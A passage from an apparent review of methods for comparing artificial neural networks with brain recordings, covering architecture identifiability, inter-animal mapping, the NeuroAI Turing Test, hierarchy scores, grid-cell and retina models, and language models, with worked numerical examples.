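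To find out, they replaced the brain with six object-recognition networks whose design they knew. AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18 are convolutional, and CORnet-S also has recurrent connections, which feed a stage's activity back into it. ViT-B/32 is a transformer, which uses attention to combine information from different patches of an image. MLP-Mixer-B/16 combines patches through fully connected layers instead. Each network was the target in turn, and all six served as candidate models. The candidate with the same architecture as the target had different random starting weights, except for the MLP-Mixer, where the two were identical.

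These conditions were much easier than those of a real experiment. The right architecture was always among the candidates, the activations contained no noise, and Han and colleagues sampled 3,000 units per layer, far more than electrodes usually reach. They used 3,200 images of synthetic objects, the kind that Brain-Score uses for V4 and IT.

Regression identified the right architecture for most target layers, but for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S another network had the highest median score. In one case, CORnet-S scored highest when the target was ResNet18. A neuroscientist with those scores would have concluded that the system had recurrent connections, which ResNet18 lacks. CKA always gave the right architecture the highest score, though some wrong ones came close. The gap between right and wrong architectures grew when Han and colleagues included every unit in the target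 layer.

To measure how clearly a method separates right from wrong, they defined an identifiability index,

I = (s₁ − s₂) / (s₁ + s₂)

where s₁ is the score of the matching architecture and s₂ is the average score of the others. If the matching network scores 0.80 and the others average 0.60, the index is 0.14. If the others average 0.75, it is only 0.03. The index was higher for deeper layers and for more realistic images. The lowest values came from pictures of texture and noise, which Brain-Score uses to test models of V1 and V2, and this was true even for early layers. That set had only 135 images, compared with at least 3,000 in the others, so its size may explain part of the difference.

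Scientists rarely have exactly the right network among their candidates. They more often want to know whether the brain uses some general kind of operation, such as convolution or attention. Han and colleagues compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers as models of three new targets, leaving out the target's own architecture. The two groups' average scores did not differ significantly for 10 of the 54 target layers under regression, or for 15 under CKA. Even where the averages differed, the scores of individual networks overlapped heavily, so a researcher who tested one network of each kind could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

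They also found that AlexNet predicts the monkey recordings about as well as it predicts another AlexNet, and that the same is true of other networks. This comparison is loose because the recordings and the artificial targets differ in noise and number of units. But it suggests that a network with exactly the right design might score no higher on these benchmarks than the wrong ones already do. So as evidence about architecture, a good fit is probably closer to the weak evidence in the earlier Bayesian calculation than to the strong evidence. Han and colleagues recommend testing architecture separately, through anatomy or with stimuli designed for the purpose. For example, one might test whether distant parts of an image interact, as they would in a densely connected network but not in one with only local connections.

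Their result counts less against the weaker claim that a layer contains the same features as IT, because networks with different operations can also learn those features.

Researchers have also run known-answer checks on other kinds of data. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) does so for simulated human judgements. In *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests*, Van Rooyen (2026) applied statistical models designed to detect two distinct states in brain recordings, unchanged, to simulated language-model data. The data varied smoothly, but the models found two states in 989 of 12,000 datasets.

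### The strictest map between two animals

Two AlexNets with different starting weights predict each other's responses imperfectly, and so do two monkey brains. Comparing a model's score with the score another brain would get is therefore fairer than comparing it with a perfect score, as long as the comparison uses the right kind of mapping between the two systems' responses.

In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani and colleagues try to find out which kind that is, building on Cao and Yamins's argument that the maps between animals should set the standard for models. They define the inter-animal transform class as the strictest set of functions that maps responses in one subject's brain area to responses in the same area of another subject as accurately as possible. One set is stricter than another if it is a proper subset of it. For example, one-to-one matches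 are a stricter set than linear maps. A strict set does not qualify if a looser one predicts better.

Nobody can search every possible set of functions, so they compared a few candidates. The strictest was soft matching, which pairs individual neurons but allows the two populations to differ in size. Ridge regression was more flexible, and a seven-layer network used as the mapping was the most flexible.

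Thobani and colleagues started with simulated animals, which were copies of a network model of mouse visual cortex that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training images. Linear regression predicted one copy's middle-layer outputs from another's only moderately well, as if the copies had learned rather different things. But the units' weighted sums, before the activation function (the nonlinear function f) was applied, were almost linearly related between copies at every layer. The copies diverged after each activation function and converged again at the next layer's weighted sums, which the researchers call the zippering effect.

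The networks used the softplus function, f(x) = ln(1 + eˣ). Suppose, for example, a unit in one copy has weighted sums of −2, 0 and 2 for three images, and a unit in another copy has 2, 0 and −2. Multiplying by −1 turns one set into the other exactly. After softplus, the outputs are 0.13, 0.69 and 2.13 in the first copy and 2.13, 0.69 and 0.13 in the second. A straight line that fits the first and last images predicts 1.56 for the middle one, but the true value is 0.69.

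The remedy, which they call the Zippering Transform, has three steps:

1. Undo the activation function in the source subject, which recovers −2, 0 and 2 in the example.
2. Apply a fitted linear map, here multiplication by −1.
3. Apply the activation function again to get the target subject's outputs.

This transform predicted one copy from another much better than linear regression did. The seven-layer network, trained on a million response patterns, was not substantially better, so the transform's accuracy was probably close to the highest possible. In an animal, the weighted sums correspond roughly to a neuron's averaged input signals, which are hard to measure, and the outputs correspond roughly to its firing rate. Since nobody knows a real neuron's exact activation function, Thobani and colleagues use an approximate version of the transform for animals. It rescales the source responses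 so that their distribution is roughly bell-shaped and uses an exponential function in the last step.

### Why strict maps can be less specific

One might expect the strictest method to be the best at telling brain areas apart. But specificity also requires a method to recognise the same area in two different subjects. Thobani and colleagues measure both with a silhouette score. For the responses of one area in one subject, it is

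s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average dissimilarity to the same area in other subjects and b is the average dissimilarity to other areas. In the simulation, layers take the place of areas. A score near 1 means that the method groups responses by area, and a score near 0 means that it barely distinguishes them. The following numbers are invented, but they put the methods in the same order as the simulation did:

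| Map | a (same layer) | b (other layers) | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft matching | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| Linear regression | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.43 |
| Seven-layer network | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| Zippering Transform | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.83 |

Soft matching makes all layers look different, even the same layer in two copies of the network. In the simulation, it also rated neighbouring layers as less alike than some layers further apart. The seven-layer mapping network makes different layers look alike, because it is flexible enough to turn one layer's responses into another's. The best map is just flexible enough to match the same layer across subjects.

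The mouse data came from 31 animals that viewed 118 stimuli while fine probes recorded from six brain areas. The methods ranked in much the same order. Soft matching predicted one mouse's responses from the others' least accurately and had low specificity, linear regression did better, and the approximate Zippering Transform predicted best. However, all the scores were limited because there were so few stimuli to fit the maps.

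In human fMRI, ridge regression did best on both criteria across seven visual areas. The Zippering Transform came close but had no advantage, perhaps because each voxel averages over so many neurons that the effect of the activation function disappears. If so, the right class depends on the instrument as well as the species, and researchers cannot assume that the class found for mouse neurons also suits human voxels.

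Thobani and colleagues also tried mapping in both directions, as Cao and Yamins had recommended, because a regression from model to brain can ignore model features that the brain lacks. They compared ordinary networks with topographic ones, whose training encourages nearby units to respond alike. Linear regression from model to brain hardly distinguished the two. Regression from brain to model separated them clearly and favoured topographic networks with a moderate spatial constraint, which had already reproduced the layout of visual cortex best. A weakness of the brain-to-model direction is that a unit that no recorded neuron predicts may still have a counterpart among the unrecorded neurons.

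Another reason for caution is that real animals differ in more than random starting weights and the order of their experiences. Thobani and colleagues compared only a few classes of map, so a stricter one might predict equally well. Their specificity measure tests whether a method can tell known areas apart, which may be easier than telling the right model of V4 from a wrong one. They have not repeated Han and colleagues' test with the new transform, so we do not know whether it would have prevented the confusion between ResNet18 and CORnet-S.

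### The NeuroAI Turing Test

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 to judge a machine by whether people could tell its behaviour from a person's. Feather and colleagues extend the idea to internal activity. To pass their NeuroAI Turing Test, a model must differ from individual brains no more than the brains differ from one another.

The researcher first chooses a measure of distance M, such as one based on regression or RSA, and calculates two sets of distances:

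Δ_brain = { M(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) for every pair of different subjects i and j }

Δ_model = { M(X_m, Xᵢ) for every subject i }

Here Xᵢ is the data from subject i and X_m is the data from the model. A statistical test then compares the two sets. The model passes if the test does not reject the hypothesis that both sets come from the same distribution, and if the model's distances are not systematically larger. A model of a whole organism must pass on both behaviour and neural activity, but researchers can also test a model of a single brain area.

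Feather and colleagues want every study to report the brain-to-brain score next to the model's. Their survey of published results shows how much this changes the picture:

| Data | Best models compared with the brain-to-brain baseline |
|---|---|
| Monkey IT, the standard object images | About 90 percent |
| Human fMRI, natural images | About 90 percent |
| Mouse visual cortex | Nearly 90 percent |
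| Rodent medial entorhinal cortex, which helps to track position | Close to it |
| Monkey dorsomedial frontal cortex | Far below |
| Human auditory cortex | Clearly below |
| Human language areas | Below |
| People's predictions of physical events (behaviour) | Below |

The baseline in the last row is agreement between people. Feather and colleagues conclude that vision researchers should move to new benchmarks instead of pursuing small improvements on the old ones.

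### What passing is worth

Failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. Suppose a laboratory has recorded from three monkeys, which gives three monkey-to-monkey distances and three model-to-monkey distances. A rank-sum test, which Feather and colleagues suggest as one option, compares the two sets by their order. There are 20 ways to divide six distances into two groups of three, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the test could never reject the model, however unlike the monkeys it was. The definition also requires that the model's distances not be systematically larger, which should catch an extreme case, but researchers must decide how much larger is too much.

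Adding monkeys helps less than the number of pairs suggests, because the pairs share animals. Ten monkeys form 45 pairs, but each monkey is in nine of them.

An equivalence test is a better way to show that two things are alike than an ordinary test that finds no difference. The researcher states in advance how large a difference would matter, then checks whether the confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside that margin. Suppose brains predict one another with an average score of 0.50 and a model scores 0.45. If the interval for the difference runs from −0.10 to 0.20, an ordinary test finds no significant difference, but the model could still be much worse than a brain. If the interval runs from 0.03 to 0.07, the ordinary test finds a significant difference, but a researcher who had set the margin at 0.10 could reasonably call the two equivalent.

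Noise can also make the baseline too easy to reach. When one brain predicts another, both sets of recordings are noisy, whereas a model's activations usually contain no noise. If two brains have a true correlation of 0.8 and each is recorded with a reliability of 0.5, their measured correlation is 0.8 × √(0.5 × 0.5), or 0.40. A model whose true correlation with each brain is 0.6 has a measured correlation of 0.6 × √0.5, or 0.42. The model therefore appears to match each brain better than the other brain does, even though its true correlation is lower.

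Feather and colleagues therefore correct for the reliability of both brains, which restores the true values of 0.8 and 0.6 in this example. The correction needs enough repeated trials to estimate reliability well, and it is harder to apply to regression. Thobani and colleagues' human data had only three showings of each image, so they corrected for noise in the predicted voxels but not in the predictor voxels. They call this a major open problem.

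A baseline may rest on little data, as a study of touch shows. Chung, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Optimized Convolutional Recurrent Networks Align with Tactile Processing in the Rodent Brain*, trained networks to recognise objects from the forces on simulated whiskers and compared them with recordings from 11 mice. They report that the networks matched the recordings better than the mice matched one another. But they used only six stimuli, so each dissimilarity matrix had 15 entries. They also evaluated 62 models and took the best layer of each, a choice that the mouse-to-mouse comparison does not allow. The result suggests that the networks are reasonable candidates, but it is weak evidence that they work like mouse cortex.

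Feather and colleagues accept that poor data can make their test too lenient, but they attribute this to the datasets rather than the test. They recommend measuring how the agreement between animals changes as one adds neurons, stimuli or repetitions. If agreement is still rising, the baseline is too low and the laboratory needs more data. If it has levelled off, the remaining differences are probably real differences between individuals. This advice is sound, but we can conclude little from a pass until someone has done that analysis.

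Feather and colleagues suggest that a model might also beat the baseline because it resembles an average brain, which would make it closer to each individual brain than those brains are to one another. Such a model might capture what brains have in common, but it would still be distinguishable from a brain.

In *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, no language-model result passed its comparison with brain-to-brain agreement. The paper explicitly does not treat the NeuroAI Turing Test as a settled standard.

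### Patterns across brain regions

Even a reliable baseline cannot separate models that all reach it. Höfling and colleagues faced this problem when several of their 47 vision models tied for first place in most regions. To decide which models were tied, they resampled the ten participants many times and calculated a 95 percent confidence interval for the top model's average score. They treated any model whose average fell inside the interval as effectively equivalent to the top one. As with other failures to find a difference, a tie under this rule does not establish that the models are equivalent, since a study with fewer participants would tend to produce wider intervals and more ties.

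The best models usually reached the brain-to-brain baseline with regression but usually fell short of it with RSA. In V1, for example, one of the top models had an RSA correlation of 0.22, 57 percent of the average between two people. Höfling and colleagues also calculated a stricter baseline by predicting each person from the average of the other nine. Averaging removes much of the noise, and this baseline was substantially higher.

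They then looked for a criterion that could break the ties. V1 in one person's brain resembles V1 in another's, but it also resembles V2 to some degree and more distant regions less. An alignment pattern is the list of these scores. For a region r in person p, compared with N regions in person t, it is

α = [ M(r in p, region 1 in t), M(r in p, region 2 in t), …, M(r in p, region N in t) ]

The study covered 19 regions. One gets a model's pattern by replacing region r with one of the model's layers, then correlates the two patterns.

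Suppose that V1 in one brain scores 1.0, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3 with V1, V2, V4 and the motion area MT in another. Model A scores 0.50, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.15 with the same regions, and model B scores 0.50, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55. The models are tied on V1, but model A's pattern of scores correlates perfectly with the brain's, and model B's has a correlation of −0.62. Model B is useful for predicting V1, but it predicts the other regions about as well, so it probably contains much that V1 does not. The correlation does not reflect that model A's scores are only half as high as the brain's, so Höfling and colleagues require a model to do well on both the ordinary score and the pattern.

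The patterns were very similar from person to person but differed between regions. Höfling and colleagues compared them with the density of nerve-fibre connections between regions, estimated from brain scans of 1,065 other people. The patterns matched the connection densities better than chance in six regions, including V1, V2 and V3, so they partly reflect anatomy.

No model's patterns resembled a brain's as closely as another brain's did. The V-JEPA 2 models matched especially poorly, although they had the highest ordinary scores overall. Requiring a good match ruled them out for most regions. It also greatly reduced the number of tied models for most regions.

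*Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) applies similar reasoning within a single region. It identifies which dimensions of a person's responses can be predicted from other people's brains, then tests whether a model recovers the same dimensions or reaches similar accuracy through different ones.

Alignment patterns do not remove the problems of a weak baseline. Höfling and colleagues divided the scores in each pattern by the average score between two people. They doubt that small differences between these normalised scores mean much when the models leave so much variance unexplained. A model can resemble a brain slightly in many ways, so models with low scores can differ for reasons that have little to do with how the brain works. Still, noise in the recordings is unlikely to explain why every model fell short, because the patterns from different people agreed closely even though their recordings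 were equally noisy.

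## Matching layers to brain areas and units to cell types

Most of the scores described so far compare one layer with one brain area. Two other claims are more specific. One is that the layers of a network match the areas of the visual system in order, and the other is that single units match known cell types.

### Early layers, early areas and early moments

In *Deep Neural Networks Reveal a Gradient in the Complexity of Neural Representations*, Güçlü and van Gerven (2014) looked for the order in fMRI recordings from one person viewing 1,870 greyscale photographs. They used an eight-layer network trained to name objects. For each of 25,915 voxels, they fitted a separate ridge regression from each layer and assigned the voxel to the layer that predicted it best. They then kept the 13 percent of voxels that the network predicted better than chance.

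| Area | Average layer assigned | Median correlation with new data |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 1.8 | 0.51 |
| V2 | 2.3 | 0.46 |
| V4 | 3.0 | 0.30 |
| Lateral occipital complex, which responds to objects | 4.9 | 0.30 |

The areas come in the expected order, although V1 and V4 are little more than one layer apart. Most of the voxels that matched the last three layers were further forward in the brain, where predictions were poor and the best layer was therefore less certain.

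Güçlü and van Gerven also found that the predicted responses of voxels assigned to neighbouring layers were the most closely related. They took this as evidence that information travels mainly between neighbouring stages of the visual system. But the predictions come from the network, whose neighbouring layers are related by construction, so the result may be weak evidence about the brain.

Cichy and colleagues tested whether the order of layers matches the order of visual processing in time as well as space, using 15 people and 118 photographs. For each layer, they found the moment when its dissimilarity matrix best matched the MEG data. This moment tended to come later for later layers, with a rank correlation of 0.35 between layer number and time. The correlation came from the last four layers, and was weak and negative among the first four. In the fMRI data, early layers matched only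 the back of the brain. Later layers matched regions further forward, in both the ventral stream and the dorsal stream, a second visual pathway that runs up into the parietal lobe.

They then repeated the timing analysis on networks with the same architecture but different training:

| Training | Correlation between layer number and time |
|---|---|
| Naming objects | 0.35 |
| Naming scenes | 0.44 |
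| Photographs with randomly assigned labels | −0.01 |
| Images of noise | −0.04 |
| None (random weights) | −0.60 |

A chain of eight stages does not produce the right order by itself. The untrained network resembled the brain recordings and matched V1 better than the trained network did, but its layers matched the MEG data in reverse order.

### How to score a hierarchy

Nonaka, Majima and colleagues (2021), in *Brain hierarchy score*, reduce the whole pattern to one number. They number five brain regions from 1 to 5: V1, V2, V3, V4 and the higher visual cortex. They then take four steps:

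1. Predict each unit's activation from the fMRI responses in each region.
2. Assign the unit to the region that predicts it best, dropping units that no region predicts better than chance.
3. Calculate Spearman's rank correlation between layer number and region number across all the remaining units.
4. Repeat the procedure in the other direction, assigning each voxel to its best layer, and average the two correlations.

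Because networks differ in depth, the analysis uses the first layer, the last layer and three random layers in between, averaging over 10,000 random selections of those three.

Suppose a network has five layers with one unit in each, and the best regions for the units are 1, 2, 4, 3 and 5. The squared differences in rank sum to 2, so the score is 1 − (6 × 2)/(5 × 24), or 0.90. If the best regions were 3, 1, 4, 2 and 5, the score would be 0.50. With many units per layer, the score also falls if units in the same layer match widely different regions. The score doesn't depend on how accurate the predictions are, so a network with weak predictions could still get a high score if the best regions were in the right order.

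Nonaka and colleagues calculated a hierarchy score for 29 networks trained to name objects. AlexNet, one of the oldest, scored 0.42, while the much more accurate ResNet-152 scored 0.14. When they used one person's brain as the model of another's, the score was 0.59. Across the networks, the hierarchy score correlated at −0.73 with accuracy on ImageNet. But in the same fMRI data, the more accurate networks were better at predicting V4 and the higher visual cortex individually. A network can therefore predict each area well even if the order of its layers doesn't match the order of the brain areas.

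One likely reason is that many accurate networks have skip connections, which carry a layer's output past the layers that follow. Simple features like those in V1 can then reappear late in the network. Adding skip connections to AlexNet lowered its score, but only slightly. Deeper networks had lower scores among the 29, which also differed in many other ways, but when Nonaka and colleagues added layers to a single network, its score tended to rise.

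The score also depends on ordering the brain regions correctly. When Nonaka and colleagues divided visual cortex along a gradient derived from the brain's activity at rest, instead of into the usual areas, the average score dropped to 0.04 or less. They concluded that the gradient is too coarse to order areas within visual cortex.

### Driving a network with brain activity

An early layer may predict V1 activity without doing the same job in the network that V1 does in the brain. *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface* (Sexton and Love, 2022) proposed a stricter test. If an area corresponds to a layer, the network should still give the right answer when researchers replace the layer's activations with activity from that area.

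Let r be the activity recorded from a brain area while a person looks at a photograph. Sexton and Love fit a linear map W so that Wr is as close as possible to a network layer's activations for the same photograph. For a new photograph, they replace the layer's activations with Wr, run only the later layers, and check the output. The network never receives the new photograph, so if it outputs "car", the information must have come from the brain recording.

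They tried this with the network VGG-16, two sets of human fMRI recordings, and recordings from V4 and IT in two monkeys. The pictures shown to the monkeys did not fit the network's categories, so for those recordings they measured how close the network's output was to its usual output for the same picture. In all three datasets, activity from every brain area, even V1, drove the network best when fed into a late layer. But when they applied the standard Brain-Score regression to the same monkey recordings, they found the familiar pattern, in which V4 matches earlier layers than IT does.

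Both results can be right because the substitution test, unlike a regression, depends only on how well a map recovers what the later layers use. Suppose a layer has two units, with activations c + 0.25 and c − 0.25 for a car and the reverse for a chair. The shared level c varies between 5 and 15 with the brightness of the picture, and the later layers output "car" if the first unit is more active. A map that recovers c perfectly but misses the small difference between the units accounts for more than 99 percent of the variance, but the network performs at chance, whereas a map that recovers only the difference accounts for less than 1 percent, and the network classifies every picture correctly.

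Sexton and Love conclude that all stages of the ventral stream contain information about object categories, and they suggest that feedback from IT carries it to the early areas. They tested this on the monkey recordings with Granger causality, which tests whether one signal's past improves a prediction of another signal based on that signal's own past. V4 predicted IT first when the signal was firing rate, but IT predicted V4 first when the signal was how well each area's activity could drive the network towards the right output. This fits the feedback account, although a third area that sent this information to IT earlier than to V4 could produce the same pattern.

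Sexton and Love address the objection that the V1 recordings were too poor to drive an early layer, which has many units and fine spatial detail. They argue that data too poor to drive a layer are also too poor to establish that the area corresponds to it. They add that the network's later layers tended to remove noise instead of amplifying it. When they used the image pixels in place of brain activity, the earliest layers worked best, so the test does not always favour late ones.

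The control answers only part of the objection, because the pixel data were free of noise and had 1,200 dimensions. It shows that good data can drive an early layer, but not that fMRI data from V1 are good enough to do so. The study is therefore strong evidence that earlier correlations had not established a functional match between V1 and early layers, but weaker evidence that there is no such match. The objection does not affect the finding that V1 activity can drive a late layer better than chance.

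Defenders of the layer-to-area link can also keep the order of stages and drop the assumption that connections are purely feedforward, as Colaço and colleagues allow. V1 might resemble an early layer in its first response and receive information about categories later. fMRI is too slow to separate that first response from the later activity.

The substitution test comes closer than regression to the causal criterion discussed earlier, because it changes the model's state and checks the effect. However, it changes nothing in the brain, so it can show that a network is able to use the information in V1, but not that the monkey or person uses it the same way.

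### Size, training and type of image

Nonaka and colleagues' results might suggest that modern networks have lost the brain's order. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, found that at least one modern family still has it. They tracked three scores in the DINOv3 networks described earlier, using fMRI from eight people and MEG from four:

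- The encoding score is an ordinary brain score, expressed as a correlation.
- The spatial score is the correlation, across brain regions, between the depth of the best layer and the region's distance from V1 in millimetres.
- The temporal score is the correlation, across layers, between a layer's depth and the time at which it best predicts the MEG signal.

The largest network, with 7 billion parameters, had a spatial score of 0.38. The main text gives its temporal score as 0.96, but a figure caption gives 0.84. Training raised the average encoding score across voxels from 0.03 to 0.09, and the best voxel reached 0.45.

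The spatial and temporal scores were both negative before training, which agrees with the reversed order in Cichy and colleagues' untrained network. The temporal score reached half its final value after 0.7 percent of training, the encoding score after about 2 percent and the spatial score after 4 percent. The match to early visual areas also developed sooner than the match to prefrontal cortex.

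Network size had a consistent but small effect. Going from 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters raised the encoding score from 0.096 to 0.107, with the largest gains in higher regions. To test the effect of image type, Raugel and colleagues trained three copies of one network, each on 10 million images of a different type. The copy trained on everyday photographs did better on all three scores than the copies trained on satellite images or microscope images of cells. This was true even in V1, which might not be expected if edge features were enough to predict V1 responses.

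The regions that the network took longest to match were also those that grow most between infancy and adulthood (r = 0.88). They had a thicker cortex, less myelin (the insulation around nerve fibres) and slower activity. Raugel and colleagues suggest that training may therefore mimic some of the brain's development. But these properties tend to change together from sensory cortex to the frontal lobes, so the four correlations are not independent evidence. Any system that learned simple features before complex ones might show the same pattern, and all the recordings came from adults. Raugel and colleagues also acknowledge that distance from V1 is only a rough measure of a region's place in the hierarchy.

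### Whether gradients follow the same order

Sörensen and colleagues' experiment on trained monkeys did not show how the brain works out the changes in IT. Artificial networks use backpropagation, which starts after a forward sweep has produced an output and calculates gradients from the last layer back to the first. Each gradient measures how much the loss would change if one quantity in the network changed slightly. If neurons did something equivalent, signals like these gradients should appear in brain recordings after the forward response and reach late areas before early ones.

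In *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images*, Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues (2026) tested this with a small DINOv3 network. They predicted fMRI and MEG recordings first from each layer's activations and then from its gradients.

| | Activations | Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between best layer and distance from V1 | 0.35 | −0.27 |
| Order of the peaks in MEG | Early layers first | All layers together |

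If the brain used backpropagation in this form, each layer's gradients should appear in the brain area that matches that layer, so the correlation of −0.27 should have been positive. The gradients should also have peaked one layer after another, starting with the last. Instead, they all peaked at the same time as the activations of the final layer.

The gradients from all eight networks that Raugel and colleagues tested predicted brain activity. They also improved on predictions from activations alone when the number of features was held equal, mostly in higher visual areas and between 0.5 and 1.7 seconds after the image appeared. Someone who looked only at prediction accuracy might have concluded that the brain uses backpropagation.

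The evidence against it is limited too. The gradients were computed from the network's objective, which may not be the brain's, and people looking at photographs may not have been learning much. The MEG data had only 30 samples per second, which was enough to show the order of the forward sweep but perhaps too few to resolve a fast backward one. Raugel and colleagues conclude that shared representations need not imply a shared learning algorithm, and they do not rule out other ways of learning from errors.

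### Networks that track position and grid cells

In mammals, the entorhinal cortex contains grid cells. Each one fires when the animal is at any of several places that form a triangular lattice across the floor. Several groups trained recurrent networks on path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's own movements, and found units with similar patterns. This suggested that the units correspond to grid cells and that the brain has grid cells because it needs to path-integrate.

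Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) challenged this explanation in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*. They trained more than 11,000 networks to estimate their position in a simulated square arena 2.2 metres wide, given a starting position and a series of velocities. They counted a network as successful if its average error was below 10 centimetres, and as possibly having grid cells if even one unit had a sufficiently grid-like pattern. Most networks learned to track position, but few developed such a unit.

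Whether grid units appeared depended on how the network had to represent its position in its output. They did not appear if the training targets were plain coordinates, or if they were simulated place cells, each with a bell-shaped response around one location. Real place cells are neurons in the hippocampus that fire in one or a few places. Grid units appeared when each simulated place cell also had a ring of inhibition around its centre, but only for certain shapes of ring. Schaeffer and colleagues found that several earlier papers described a function for these targets that did not produce grids, while the published code used a different function.

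Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2019), in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, had already supplied a theory that helps to explain this. During training, patterns of activity grow roughly as if positions excited or inhibited each other according to how strongly their targets are correlated. Suppose the interaction at distance x is a narrow excitatory bump minus a wider inhibitory one:

f(x) = α_E exp(−x²/2σ_E²) − α_I exp(−x²/2σ_I²)

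Here the α's are strengths and the σ's are widths. Up to a constant, the growth of a wave with spatial frequency k then depends on

f̃(k) = α_E σ_E exp(−σ_E²k²/2) − α_I σ_I exp(−σ_I²k²/2)

and the fastest-growing wave is the one for which this is largest. Without inhibition, the maximum is at k = 0, which means uniform activity and no grid. With α_E = 1, σ_E = 1, α_I = 0.25 and σ_I = 2, the maximum is at k ≈ 0.68, and the pattern repeats every 2π/0.68, or about 9.2 units of distance. If we double both widths, the spacing doubles.

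Researchers therefore set the spacing of the grid when they choose the width of the targets, and Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed this in trained networks. Real grid cells form several groups, or modules, whose spacings increase by a factor of roughly 1.4 from one to the next. Almost all the networks with grid units had only one module.

Counting the networks that develop grid units is not decisive by itself, because nobody knows how often evolution would have tried each setting, though the search did concentrate on settings that had worked before. A test with more realistic targets gives stronger evidence. Real place cells have firing fields of varying width, often fire in several places and have no ring of inhibition. When Schaeffer and colleagues kept the ring but gave the targets varied widths and several firing places, the networks tracked position just as well but did not develop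 grid units.

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023) defend the models in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*. They use the theory of pattern formation to explain when and why grid units emerge, and stress the role of firing rates that cannot be negative. They also report that trained networks generalise earlier hand-designed models of path integration and fit neural responses significantly better. On this view, the fact that grids appear only under certain conditions does not count against the models, because the theory specifies those conditions.

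This reply can defend the claim that path integration produces grid cells when combined with particular constraints, but not the simpler claim that path integration is enough. Its defenders still need independent evidence that the brain has those constraints. The theory is still disputed. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) argue in *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* that biological grid cells probably have a different origin from the units in trained networks. Later theoretical work has obtained several modules by combining path integration with a nonlinear objective for encoding position.

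Networks of this kind predict recordings from mouse entorhinal cortex nearly as well as recordings from other mice do, but this result is inconclusive because the networks contain few grid units. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the scores reflect high dimensionality, a possibility also raised in the dispute over vision models. In a small comparison, network types with higher-dimensional activity had higher published scores, but the researchers caution that this is not yet strong evidence.

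### Retina models and recorded interneurons

In the retina, bipolar and amacrine cells process signals from the light receptors and pass them to ganglion cells, which send them to the brain. Tanaka, Nayebi and colleagues (2019), in *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience*, examined a three-layer convolutional network that had learned to reproduce the responses of salamander ganglion cells to natural films. The network was trained only on recordings from ganglion cells, so its internal units did not have to resemble the cells in between. Tanaka and colleagues report that earlier work had nevertheless found units in the network that responded much like recorded bipolar and amacrine cells. The network also reproduced the retina's responses to eight kinds of artificial stimulus that were not in its training data.

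One of these is the omitted stimulus response, in which a ganglion cell fires a large burst when a regularly flashing light skips a flash. The burst comes at about the time the cell would have responded to the missing flash. To find out how the network produces this burst, Tanaka and colleagues divided the network's output among the units of its first layer. A unit's contribution is its input from the stimulus multiplied by the average slope of the output with respect to that input, as the stimulus grows from nothing to full strength. For example, if the output is max(0, 2z₁ − z₂) and a stimulus gives z₁ = 3 and z₂ = 2, the contributions are 6 and −2, which add up to the output of 4.

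The first layer has 10,368 units, but they are copies of eight filters at different positions. Since the flash fills the whole field of view, Tanaka and colleagues could add up the copies and compare just eight contributions. Three filters were enough to reproduce the response. One behaves like an OFF cell and accounts for most of the response to the ordinary flashes. The other two behave like ON cells and produce the burst. One of the ON filters responds to several recent flashes, so its contribution depends on how fast they come, while the other responds only to the last flash. The balance between the two therefore changes with the flash rate, and this shifts the time of the burst to match the flash rate.

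The same method gave simple circuits for three other responses, including one that compensates for the retina's own delays when an object moves. These circuits largely agreed with explanations that physiologists had already proposed, which supports the method, but less strongly than a successful prediction would. The three-filter circuit is a new hypothesis, and Tanaka and colleagues did not test it on a retina.

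The retinal circuit is easier to test than the grid-cell claim because it involves specific cells that physiologists can record from and block with drugs. Drug experiments had already suggested that the omitted stimulus response needs ON bipolar cells. An older theory required bipolar cells to oscillate in time with the flashes, but direct recordings suggest that they do not. Recordings could also count against the new circuit if nobody found ON cells with the two different time courses. The grid-cell claim is about the objective that the brain optimises, which physiologists cannot record directly. Different objectives can produce the same cells, and a single objective can have several solutions. The researchers who built the grid-cell models also knew in advance which pattern they hoped to find. The retina network, in contrast, learned only from ganglion cells, so physiologists could compare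 its internal units with cells it had not been trained on.

The retinal link still needs to be checked in other networks. Tanaka and colleagues leave open whether networks with different starting weights, designs or training recordings would reduce to the same three filters. If those networks did not, an experiment on bipolar cells would test only one of several solutions that fit the ganglion cells equally well.

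## Does the brain's language system predict the next word?

The grid-cell researchers inferred what the brain computes from what they had trained a network to do. The best-known inference of this kind is about language. A language model is a network trained on large amounts of text, usually to predict each word from the words before it. When people and a language model receive the same text, the model's activations predict activity in the brain's language network. The language network is a set of regions, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, that respond more to sentences than to strings of made-up words. One explanation is that the language network also predicts the next word.

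The claim that the language system predicts the next word could mean that the brain forms expectations about coming words while a person reads or listens. Electrical recordings give this some support, since brain responses change when a word is unexpected. The claim could also mean that prediction is the objective that shaped the language network, through learning or evolution. This second reading links a training objective to a brain function and is much harder to test.

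### The 2021 comparison

Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues compared 43 models with three sets of brain recordings in *The neural architecture of language* (2021). The simplest models were static word embeddings, which give a word the same list of numbers wherever it appears. Most of the others were contextual models, whose activations for a word also depend on the surrounding text. Each model's score was the brain score of its best layer divided by the noise ceiling. GPT2-XL, which has about 1.5 billion parameters and predicts each word from the earlier ones, did best overall.

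| Data | Participants | Noise ceiling (correlation) | GPT2-XL, share of ceiling |
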